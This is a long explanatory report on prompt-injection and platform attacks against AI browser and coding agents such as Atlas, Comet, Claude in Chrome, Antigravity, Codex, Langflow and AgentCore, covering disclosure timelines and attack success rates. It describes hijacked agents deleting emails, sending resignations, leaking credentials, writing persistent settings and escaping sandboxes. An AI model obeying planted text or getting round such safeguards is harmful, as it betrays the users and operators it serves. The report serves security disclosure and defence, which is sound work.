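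Before Stuckey's statement, Willison had written that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". The statement addresses only part of this concern. Rapid response and model training don't depend on the user, but the user still has to choose the mode, word the request carefully and watch the agent. If users have to watch every click, the agent saves them little effort.

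### The automated attacker

On 22 December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a way to find attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI had built an attacker out of a language model and trained it to trick the browser agent into harmful tasks such as sending emails or moving money. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The attacker writes a piece of text that someone might plant in an email or web page.
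2. A simulator works out what the browser agent would do if it came across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the simulated agent's actions and reasoning, so the attacker can see where the attempt went wrong.
4. The attacker revises the text and tries again, often several times, before it settles on a final version.
5. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever led to success.
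6. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to ignore the attacks that beat the old one, and sends it out to users.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because it is hard to tell whether a long attack is working until it ends. The record of the agent's reasoning gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see it because OpenAI doesn't show it to users. These records can also reveal weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the standing safety instructions. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new trick, it can add it to the process.

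In OpenAI's published example, an attacker put an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, took its instructions as genuine and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI presents the attack as a concrete exploit that its system found and that the company then used to harden Atlas. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the example hypothetical, which is true of the user and the inbox.

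According to OpenAI, the automated attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI's post doesn't include the number of attacks found, their success rate, or how much the retraining reduced that rate, so it's unclear whether the December update made Atlas slightly safer or much safer. It would also help to know how the retrained agent did against kinds of attack that the automated attacker had never produced, since outsiders may come up with them.

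The two big laboratories seemed to disagree on that point. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". OpenAI's result is consistent with this, since an automated system can find some attacks that people miss even if people find many that it doesn't. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security had a more basic doubt, and told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wanted clearer limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

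OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Its advice to users, which had hardly changed since October, was to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully, and give the agent specific tasks.

### Comet

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, came out before Atlas and had the same problem earlier. In August 2025, Brave's security team hid instructions in a Reddit post behind a spoiler tag. According to The Hacker News, the instructions led Comet to extract the user's email address and a one-time passcode, the kind websites send to confirm a login. In October, Brave added that Comet would also follow commands hidden in an image when the user took a screenshot of it, an attack that filtering hidden text out of web pages would not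 stop.

Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had a reason to publicise these flaws, but it had much less reason to invent them, and others have since attacked Comet successfully. Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password in September 2025, and users could add the password manager's extension to Comet. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, had already shown that a hijacked Comet could reach files. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* then showed that the agent could also be used to take over a user's 1Password vault, giving the attacker access to every account whose password was stored there. The attacker didn't need to break 1Password's login, because the agent was working in a browser where the user had already unlocked the extension.

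### Claude for Chrome: a small pilot with published failure rates

Anthropic released its browser agent more slowly. On 26 August 2025 it offered Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, to 1,000 paying subscribers and published the results of its own attacks on the extension. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude read a false claim in an email that the employer's security team wanted messages deleted, and it deleted the user's emails without asking.

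The safeguards lowered the rate to 11.2%. They required Claude to ask before risky actions such as purchases, blocked it from banking sites and some other categories of site, and added classifiers, smaller programs that look for suspicious text. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode in which Claude asked for fewer approvals, so people who approved each step may have faced a lower risk.

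Anthropic presented the 11.2% attack success rate as progress. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called it "a catastrophic failure rate", though he credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. Both descriptions are fair, because the rate had halved but an attacker who can send ten emails would still expect about one to work.

In November Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its most expensive personal plan and put it through a harder test. An automated attacker combined tricks already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then the newest model, 1.4% of attempts succeeded. Most of the improvement came from new safeguards in the software around the model. With the old safeguards, replacing the older Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 reduced the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and changing only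 the safeguards reduced it to 2.0%.

A success rate of 1.4% per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. The true figure is likely to be lower because real attempts aren't independent: an agent that resists one version of a trick will probably resist a similar one. Anthropic itself called a 1% rate a "meaningful risk" and added that no browser agent is immune.

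The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, has since become available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two main safeguards around the model. Programs called probes scan whatever Claude reads for likely injections and warn Claude when they find one. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. By default, Claude no longer waits for the user to approve each action, but users can turn approvals back on.

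By then, none of the old test's attacks worked against new models, even without the extra safeguards, so it was useless for comparing them. Anthropic retired the test and had professional testers supply stronger attacks.

| Announcement | Attacks used | Model | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 pilot | 123 test cases | Claude (version not given) | 23.6% | 11.2% |
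| November 2025 beta | automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| General release, 2026 | stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| General release, 2026 | the same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| General release, 2026 | the same stronger attacks | Fable 5 | not given | 0.3% |

The most informative rows are the two for Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025. The rate was 1.4% when Anthropic announced it and 16.7% on the later test. The increase came from better attacks rather than a worse model, although Anthropic also changed some settings and how it graded results. The newest rates of 0% may also rise as attacks improve.

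They are still a large improvement, since Opus 5 resisted attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 about one time in six. For Fable 5, Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity. The Decoder reports a similar result from the document Anthropic published with Opus 5, in which no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

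### Manifold's forged clicks

All those percentages measure how often planted text misleads the model. In 2026, researchers found a way to misuse Claude for Chrome without misleading the model.

Many people install several browser extensions, for example to block advertisements or check spelling, and some of these can run their own code on the pages a user visits. In late April, LayerX found that Claude's extension accepted instructions from any code running on Anthropic's website claude.ai, without checking whose code it was. A malicious extension could therefore give Claude any instructions. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack*, any other extension could exploit it.

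In May Anthropic restricted such orders to nine fixed tasks, but it didn't restrict who could give them, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. Manifold Security, another security company, found that a rogue extension could still start one of the tasks by faking a click on the web page, because Claude's extension didn't check whether a click came from a person. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

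Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting, which required the user to approve the task before Claude read anything. The rating rose to 9.6 if the user had told Claude to act without asking, in which case the task ran immediately. The choice of Claude model made no difference because the fault was in the extension's ordinary code.

Some reports overstated the attack's reach. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) says that any extension could carry it out, while The Hacker News (2026) specifies that the extension must have permission to run code on claude.ai. Malwarebytes lists sending emails among the possible results, which is hard to reconcile with the restriction to nine tasks. The Hacker News deserves more weight because its staff downloaded the extension and examined the code.

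Manifold told Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report the next day, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. Eight versions later, on 7 July, the relevant code was unchanged. There was still no fix on 14 July, 54 days after the report, though Manifold thought one extra line of code would be enough. Anthropic had not responded publicly, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was working on a fix or had accepted the risk. Nobody has reported a victim.

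The delay is odd, given that the clipboard repair in Atlas took a week at most. A false click is much easier to rule out than a misleading sentence, yet a lab that retrains its models against new injections can evidently still leave a simple software fault in place for weeks.

### The products in late 2026

Atlas no longer exists. OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026, less than nine months after the launch, that the browser's last day would be 9 August, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI was moving the agent into the ChatGPT desktop app, a Chrome extension and its programming tool Codex, and security was not the reason. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the new version can handle downloads, which agent mode in Atlas could not do at launch, but gives no attack rates for it.

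A few days before the shutdown, Zenity presented new attacks at Black Hat, a large security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that they worked against Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, and the assistants built into Chrome and Edge. An attacker needed only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim didn't have to click anything. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* adds that asking the user for approval did not always stop the attacks, and that the research did not confirm widespread use by criminals.

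These demonstrations don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's near-zero rates. Zenity may have tested older models or safeguards, since conference research usually takes months. Anthropic's figures cover only the attacks in its test, while Zenity was free to look for others. The demonstrations also don't show how many attempts failed first.

In September, a researcher showed that a malicious extension could take over the agents in Comet, Claude in Chrome, Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the extension needed only the permissions people routinely give an ad blocker, and that the same method worked on all five products. Most of the public evidence on Comet comes from demonstrations like this by outsiders, and there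 is no series of test results like Anthropic's to compare them with.

Malicious extensions could also use Claude to attack beyond the browser. On 4 November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Dispatch, a feature that let people send work from a phone or browser to the Claude program on their computer. An extension able to control claude.ai could use the flaw to run code on that computer or on another one signed in to the same Claude account, so an extension in someone's home browser could reach their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose employer sells protection against this kind of attack, argues that other Claude features still let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

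## Google Antigravity: a serious flaw found within 24 hours

A coding agent writes and changes software by reading a project's files, editing them and running programs to test the result. Google Antigravity, released on 18 November 2025, combines such an agent with a code editor. TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google’s Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) explains that developers can give several agents separate tasks and leave them to plan, carry out and check the work in the editor, the command line and a web browser.

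Developers often open projects that strangers wrote, for example to try a library or fix a bug. This was risky even before coding agents, because many projects include settings that determine which programs the editor runs when it builds or tests the code. A coding agent adds a risk because it also reads the project's text, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The agent usually has the developer's own permissions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) points out that developers' computers often also hold keys to cloud services and the right to publish software to other people.

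Many projects now include an instruction file for AI agents, often named AGENTS.md, that explains how to run the tests or which tools to use. The agent reads it before starting work. According to Prompt Security, the specification for these files has no security model and gives no guidance on files from untrusted authors. An attacker who plants a sentence in an email has to get the model to mistake it for an instruction, but the agent is supposed to follow sentences in an instruction file.

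### One week in November

The security company Mindgard found a way to turn such instructions into lasting control of a developer's computer. The dates come from Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 November | Google released Antigravity |
| 19 November | Mindgard found the flaw and reported it to Google |
| 20 November | Google replied that it was investigating |
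| 21 November | Google closed the report as "intended behavior" and a known issue; Mindgard objected and Google reopened it |
| 25 November | Google broadened the wording of its list of known issues; Mindgard published the flaw; Google passed the report to its product team |

Finding the flaw took a day, and the public learned of it a week after launch, while it was still unrepaired.

Google's list had two entries, one about planted text causing the agent to leak data and one about planted text causing it to run commands. The entry on commands applied only if the user let the agent run some of them without asking, and Google invited reports of attacks that worked with that setting off. Mindgard's attack worked with it off, so Google's wording supports Mindgard's objection. Willison (2025) noted that "intended behavior" was an odd label for the listed problems, since Google was working to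 fix them. Google later told Mindgard that the flaw seemed too minor for a reward, though a panel would still consider it.

Other researchers also found flaws quickly, partly because Antigravity drew on the code of an existing editor, Windsurf, which Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf in May 2025 and checked whether Antigravity still had them. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, which Rehberger published on the same day as Mindgard's report, describes five flaws, several of them inherited from Windsurf. The five do not include the flaw Mindgard found.

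### How trust in one folder became lasting access

When someone opens a project folder, Antigravity asks whether they trust its authors. If they say yes, it sends the project's rules to the model with every message. Google's standing instructions required the model to follow "user-defined rules" without exception, which in practice included rules that came with a stranger's project.

Mindgard's test project contained a rule that made the agent copy a settings file from the project into the folder where Antigravity keeps settings for all projects. Those settings can list programs for Antigravity to start when it opens, normally to connect extra tools. The user only had to type "hi" for the agent to copy the file. From then on, Antigravity ran Mindgard's harmless test program at every launch, before the user had opened or trusted anything. Uninstalling Antigravity left the settings file behind,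 so a new installation ran the program again. The user had to find and delete the file by hand.

HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw also persisted by changing a file, but it depended on the model following the planted text in each new session. Mindgard's attack had to mislead the model only once, because ordinary software carried out the remaining steps.

Several settings should have prevented this. By default, Antigravity was supposed to stop the agent from working with files outside the project, but the agent wrote to one anyway. Mindgard also chose the strictest options for approving the agent's work and commands, but the attack still succeeded without a confirmation request.

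The attack fits the usual definition of prompt injection, because the instructions came from an attacker. Mindgard argues that it was not prompt injection, since the agent was obeying rules that Antigravity had instructed it to obey. Mindgard's point matters for the fix, because training a model to distrust text it comes across will do little if the product presents the attacker's text as rules it must follow.

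### No confirmed date for the fix

It is unclear whether or when Google fixed the flaw Mindgard found. Mindgard's current disclosure page, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives dates for the discovery, the report and the publication, but none for a fix. An older Mindgard page, *Google Antigravity* (2025), dates the fix to 15 November, three days before Antigravity came out. The dates on that page are probably leftover placeholders.

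CipherWatch (2026) reports that Google fixed the flaw in April 2026, along with a second flaw in Antigravity's file search. But it credits Mindgard with finding both, although Pillar found the second and says Google fixed it in February. Google's product team had not yet decided whether a fix was needed when Google sent the last message that Mindgard reproduces, on 25 November. AVID (2026), a public database of flaws in AI systems, records no fix either.

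Google did repair other faults in Antigravity during those months. In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) describe one in the Mac version that exposed the user's login token to other devices on the same network. Google paid them a reward and told them it had released a fix in January 2026.

### The file search that Secure Mode did not check

Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, limits network access, blocks changes outside the project folder and runs the agent's commands in a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that a hijacked agent could get around all three restrictions by searching for a file.

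Antigravity's search tool takes a file name from the agent and passes it to a separate search program. That program also accepts options, some of which can start other programs. Antigravity didn't check whether the "file name" was really an option, so an attacker could use a search to run code. Secure Mode restricted commands, but Antigravity classed the search as a built-in tool and ran it before those restrictions took effect.

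Lisichkin reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and Google marked it as fixed on 28 February, 52 days later. Pillar published it on 20 April, when users could already have installed the fix.

The unchecked file name is an old kind of mistake with a known fix. As with SQL injection, the developer can separate values from commands, here by telling the search program where its options end. Lisichkin thinks that fixing tools one at a time will not be enough, and wants everything the agent does to run in isolation. This seems right, because if a check covers only certain tools, its designers have to think of every other tool that could do the same harm. A check made when the operating system starts a program or opens a file applies no matter which tool the agent used.

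Even a check there can miss an attack that takes effect later. In July 2026 Cohen and colleagues described seven ways around the restrictions in the coding agents Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a program outside it later ran or trusted. In one case, an agent in Cursor changed part of a project's Python installation, and an editor extension then ran it without a sandbox. The restrictions therefore have to cover what other programs do with the agent's files. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises people to review files an agent has changed as they would a contribution from a stranger.

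Google rated the two Antigravity findings in this series as hard to exploit. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. That account may be incomplete. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, since version 2.1.1, released on 22 June, the agent has to ask before it opens certain sensitive folders in strict mode. One of them is the editor settings folder that Pillar used in one of its two attacks.

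### Does it matter that the user must trust the project first?

An attacker can use the flaw Mindgard found only if the victim opens a malicious project and chooses to trust it. Google downgraded one of Pillar's later findings partly because that attack also required the victim to trust a malicious project.

Mindgard replies that Antigravity's users have no real choice about trusting a project. In Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Antigravity is based, people can refuse and still do most of their work. If they refuse in Antigravity, the agent's chat window shows a loading message forever. Since everyone must answer "yes" to use the product, Google learns very little from the answer about whom they trust. The warning also mentioned only unsafe actions that could leak or destroy data, so someone who accepts that risk for one folder hasn't agreed to let the folder's author run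 programs every time the editor opens.

The objection is more convincing for people who would have run the stranger's code anyway. When researchers showed that a malicious software library could plant an instruction file for Codex, OpenAI similarly concluded, according to NVIDIA, that this added little to the risk of using a compromised library. If an attacker's code is already running with the user's permissions, it can usually change the user's settings without an agent.

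But people also use agents to inspect code before deciding whether to run it. The AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack in which the user only asks an agent to assess a third-party library. The planted text was in the README, the description that comes with almost every project, and the agent ran the attacker's program as part of its security check. A README doesn't trigger the warning that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows when a project contains certain settings files (The Hacker News, 2026). Telling these users to trust a project first makes little sense, since they are asking the agent to help them decide whether to trust it.

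### A stranger's bug report

In some settings, an attack doesn't require anyone to open a folder. The Claude Code GitHub Action lets software projects on GitHub run Anthropic's agent automatically, for example to review proposed changes. Each job runs on a server that may hold access keys for Anthropic's models and other services. On a public project, strangers can post bug reports and comments that the agent may read.

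Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic had protected only some of the agent's tools. When strangers could trigger the agent, it ran commands in a sandbox, and Anthropic had removed the keys from that sandbox. But the file-reading tool ran outside it, in the main program, which still had the keys. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers used planted text to make the agent read out its Anthropic key. They also got past the model's tendency to withhold keys and a GitHub filter that hides them.

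This is much the same mistake as the one in Antigravity's file search, but Anthropic fixed it faster, on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it. The fix made the file-reading tool refuse to open a list of sensitive system files. That stops the attack Microsoft found, but it doesn't protect sensitive files missing from the list. Cohen and colleagues criticise one of Antigravity's sandboxes for the same weakness.

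Microsoft had started looking because people were already trying prompt injection on public GitHub projects that used various companies' agents. In one case, someone got an agent to propose a change that would have stolen login tokens from visitors to a documentation website. The target was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing the method there before using it elsewhere.

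### Malware in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction near the end for the agent to install a known malicious package. Forever blocked the installation before any code ran, so the attack did not compromise the computer.

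The file was in the Downloads folder, where the customer had started a coding agent. Nobody knows how it got there. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, and David reports that in BleepingComputer's tests, Chrome, Edge and Firefox allowed this by default but showed a notification. Forever found that about half of its customers start agents in that folder. The vpnlab.io article *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that those customers had started Claude Code there more than 1,300 times. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

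Forever then tested the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated machine. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts, though most runs used a harmless substitute for the malware. The file also made Codex change its general settings so that later sessions in any folder would start the attacker's program. For Claude Code, Forever wrote a different file, which caused a login token to leak in about half the tests. The two rates are for different attacks, but Forever did find Claude harder to fool.

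### Eleven months later

The October file used almost the same method as Mindgard's test project. In both cases, an instruction file in one folder led the agent to change settings that applied everywhere, and ordinary software then started the attacker's program in later sessions. Mindgard had demonstrated this on a Google product, and eleven months later it worked on an OpenAI product with a file that a real attacker had written. Mindgard gave no success rate, so it is unclear whether coding agents had begun to fail this way less often.

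Developers had fixed many flaws in the meantime. By July, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had released three patches in six months against malicious settings files, but the README attack bypassed all of them. Instruction files are harder to deal with because agents are meant to obey them, and more agents now read the same ones. Cornelißen reports that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in projects that lack its own kind of instruction file.

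Some developers now rely on that obedience. The Linux project NetworkManager uses its instruction file to identify contributions written by AI (Churchill, 2026, *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*). In the file, the project asks agents to include the rare word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief, in any message they write to the project, and it checks for the word automatically.

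## Langflow and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: attacks on platforms that run agents

Companies rarely write all of an agent themselves. Many build it in a ready-made tool that connects a model to their data and services, or pay a cloud provider to run it. One platform may run a customer-service bot, an invoice checker and several unfinished experiments, and it often stores the credentials they all use. An attacker who breaks into the platform can reach every agent on it, possibly without writing any text for a model to read.

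Two platforms that run agents had serious flaws in 2026: Langflow, free software that people install on their own servers, and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a paid cloud service. Attackers targeted an ordinary vulnerability in Langflow's code, while researchers got into AgentCore by chatting with an agent.

### A public entrance to Langflow

Langflow's users build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. A box might contain a model, a database search or some Python code, and the finished diagram is called a flow. The project has more than 145,000 stars on GitHub. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the cloud-security company Sysdig, takes its title from the catalogue number of a flaw in Langflow. It says Langflow servers are attractive targets because they hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and company databases, and because many belong to data-science teams that may install updates less promptly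 than the people who run a company's main systems.

An owner can make a flow public so that strangers can run it without logging in. Langflow should then have loaded the owner's saved diagram, but if the request included a different diagram, Langflow used that one instead. Diagrams can contain Python code, so anyone could send code to the server, and Langflow would run it without a sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

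Langflow had an earlier, similar flaw, which CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in May 2025. The developers fixed it by requiring a login, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Requiring a login would work less well for the new flaw, because public flows are meant for people without an account. A better fix is for the server to ignore any diagram the visitor sends and run only the saved one.

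### The first thirty hours

Within hours of the advisory, the public notice describing the flaw, Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys across several cloud providers and regions.

| Time since the advisory | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | GitHub's database published the advisory, at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026 |
| 19 hours 59 minutes | the first attempt to exploit the flaw reached a decoy |
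| 20 hours | a second address joined in |
| 20 hours 34 minutes | steady scanning of several decoys began |
| 21 to 24 hours | attackers with their own scripts looked around the decoys |
| 24 hours 50 minutes | an attacker copied a decoy's keys and passwords |
| up to 30 hours | attackers searched for databases and files of secrets |

The first four IP addresses sent the same code within 35 minutes of each other. It ran one harmless command and reported the result, which was enough to show that the server was vulnerable. Sysdig thinks a single operator was behind all four. The requests carried the name of Nuclei, a scanning tool, but Nuclei's official collection had no test for this flaw yet, so someone had probably written one privately. That person may have been compiling a list of targets for later, though a researcher counting vulnerable servers might have sent similar requests.

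The next visitors had clearer intentions. One looked through the decoy's files and then tried to make it download a second program from a server prepared in advance. Shortly before hour 25, another collected the decoy's environment variables, settings where programs often store keys, and then read files containing passwords. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) counts this as the first successful theft of sensitive data.

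Sysdig recorded attacks from only six IP addresses in 48 hours. The two that did the most damage sent stolen data to the same server, so they may have belonged to one operator or to two who shared a toolkit. Two people could have carried out all the attacks. Pillar's OpenClaw decoy had similarly few visitors.

All the attacks Sysdig documents, including the theft of keys, were on its own honeypots. Its report doesn't name any real victims, although the headline says attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines" and the introduction describes stolen credentials that gave access to connected databases. There probably were real victims, since people who scan the internet for vulnerable servers are unlikely to find only decoys.

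CISA counts an attempt on a honeypot as exploitation, so the flaw already qualified for the agency's catalogue on 18 March. CISA had not yet listed it when Sysdig published its report the next day.

### How firm is the 20-hour figure?

The figure measures the time from disclosure to first exploitation, and both ends are uncertain. According to an early copy of GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), Langflow published the advisory in its own project on 16 March. GitHub's reviewed database, which many security tools use, listed it the following evening, and Sysdig measured from that listing. If the attackers were watching the project itself, they could have known about the flaw earlier and had more than 30 hours.

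The first attack may also have come less than 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig set up its decoys after the advisory came out, and an attacker could have hit a real server before reaching one of them. The 20-hour figure is based on when Sysdig first saw an attack, so the true gap may be shorter or longer, but it was days at most.

Sysdig presents the case as part of a trend, citing Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 flaws. The project puts the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 771 days for 2018 and only hours for 2024. Some of that drop is probably real, but some may come from how the median is calculated. As with the seven unbroken agents, the figures leave out flaws from 2024 that nobody has attacked yet, so the recent median is based mostly on flaws that were exploited quickly. For companies that can't install updates within hours, Sysdig recommends software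 that detects attacks as they happen, which it also sells.

### Attacking without published code

Sysdig found no public exploit code for the flaw at the time of the first attack and concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory. That's plausible, because the advisory named the vulnerable function and explained how it came to run a visitor's code. Exploiting the flaw took a single request and no login. Langflow is also open source, so attackers could test the request on their own copy until it worked.

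Sysdig checked for code on GitHub, but the flaw's discoverer also wrote about it on the blogging site Medium. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, links to that article and labels it as containing an exploit. The attackers could have copied from the article if it appeared before the afternoon of 18 March.

A vaguer advisory might have delayed the attackers a little, but people running Langflow needed the same details to protect themselves. Sysdig advised anyone without a fixed version to block outside access to the vulnerable function, which requires knowing which function it is, or to switch off public flows.

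### The fix was version 1.9.0

Users who wanted to patch the flaw got conflicting advice. An early copy of GitHub's advisory lists every version up to 1.8.1 as affected and gives no patched version. Public sources then suggested that the next version, 1.8.2, had fixed the flaw. According to the security company Penligent, another security company, JFrog, reported on 26 March that it had tested 1.8.2 and could still exploit the flaw in both the Python package and the Docker image.

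According to the official description, Langflow versions before 1.9.0 are vulnerable. GitHub, which hosts the project and its advisory, sent that description to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 20 March. The NVD lists 1.8.2 as vulnerable, along with several test builds of 1.9.0. So people who had upgraded to 1.8.2 and thought they were safe were still exposed.

Langflow 1.9.0, the first finished release with the fix, reached Python's public package library on 14 April, 28 days after the advisory entered GitHub's database. Attackers had been using the flaw since the first or second day of that period. Sysdig emphasizes that organisations take about 20 days to install a typical update, but here even an owner who installed every update on the day it came out would have been vulnerable for all 28 days unless they closed off the server or the public flows.

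### From one chat to every agent in the account

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs agents for its customers on a service called AgentCore. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which should stop a hijacked agent from reaching other agents. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports that Zenity Labs published a way around that separation on 8 October 2026, to coincide with a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto.

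*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the attack worked. An agent in the cloud has to prove its identity to other AWS services, so an internal service in its virtual machine gives it temporary credentials. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could fetch web pages. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. An agent with a command line instead of the web tool also complied.

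In this first step, direct prompt injection led to tool misuse. The owner had given the agent a tool for reading the web that could also reach the internal service. Zenity argued that changing the tools would not solve this, because "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level".

The researchers no longer needed the agent after that. Its credentials also worked from an outside computer, and how much they opened depended on the agent's role, AWS's term for a set of permissions. The default role covered all AgentCore agents in the same account and region (a region is a group of data centres). With it, the researchers could:

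- list the other agents and download their source code
- send requests to internal agents that were never meant to be public
- read other users' private conversations
- retrieve stored keys for outside services
- change what other agents remembered

An AWS account normally belongs to one organisation, so an attacker could have used a shop's public chatbot to reach the shop's internal finance agent. The attack did not cross into other customers' accounts, although some headlines about "every agent" are easy to misread as meaning that it did.

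Changing the agents' memories did the most lasting harm. The researchers added notes to other agents' long-term memory that made those agents fetch instructions from an outside address before every answer. These notes stay until someone finds them, whereas stolen credentials expire within hours. HiddenLayer had done much the same to OpenClaw in February, but each victim's agent had to read a hostile web page first. On AgentCore, the attacker could write to the memory of agents that had never seen any hostile text.

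Cornelißen thinks the only new part is how little skill it took to steal the machine's credentials, and that cloud engineers have known for years about stolen credentials that give access to far too much.

The attack depended on three conditions: strangers could talk to the agent, the agent had a tool that could reach the internal service, and its owner had kept the default role. It's unknown how many customers met all three. If a customer had written a narrow role, following the rule of least privilege, the attack would have compromised only that agent.

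### Amazon's changes and its reply

Zenity's own record of its dealings with AWS, as reproduced by Cornelißen, covers more than nine months.

| Date | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can give away their credentials | 0 |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad | 18 |
| 14 February | AWS moves AgentCore to a stricter version of the credentials service | 51 |
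| 25 February | AWS says it is working on the cause; the default role stays the same | 62 |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" | 108 |
| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged | 179 |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much more restricted | 278 |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes | 287 |

The February change made it harder to get credentials out of newly deployed agents. AWS made the larger change, narrowing the default role, 161 to 260 days after Zenity reported the problem. Zenity doesn't know the exact date, but it was between 22 June and 29 September. The role can no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve keys from AWS's main store of secrets.

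AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. A spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". That is a fair description of the credentials service, since cloud programs are meant to collect their own credentials. It is much less convincing for the default role, because few customers would expect a public chatbot to have permission to read every other agent's conversations, even if this was documented. AWS eventually removed that permission.

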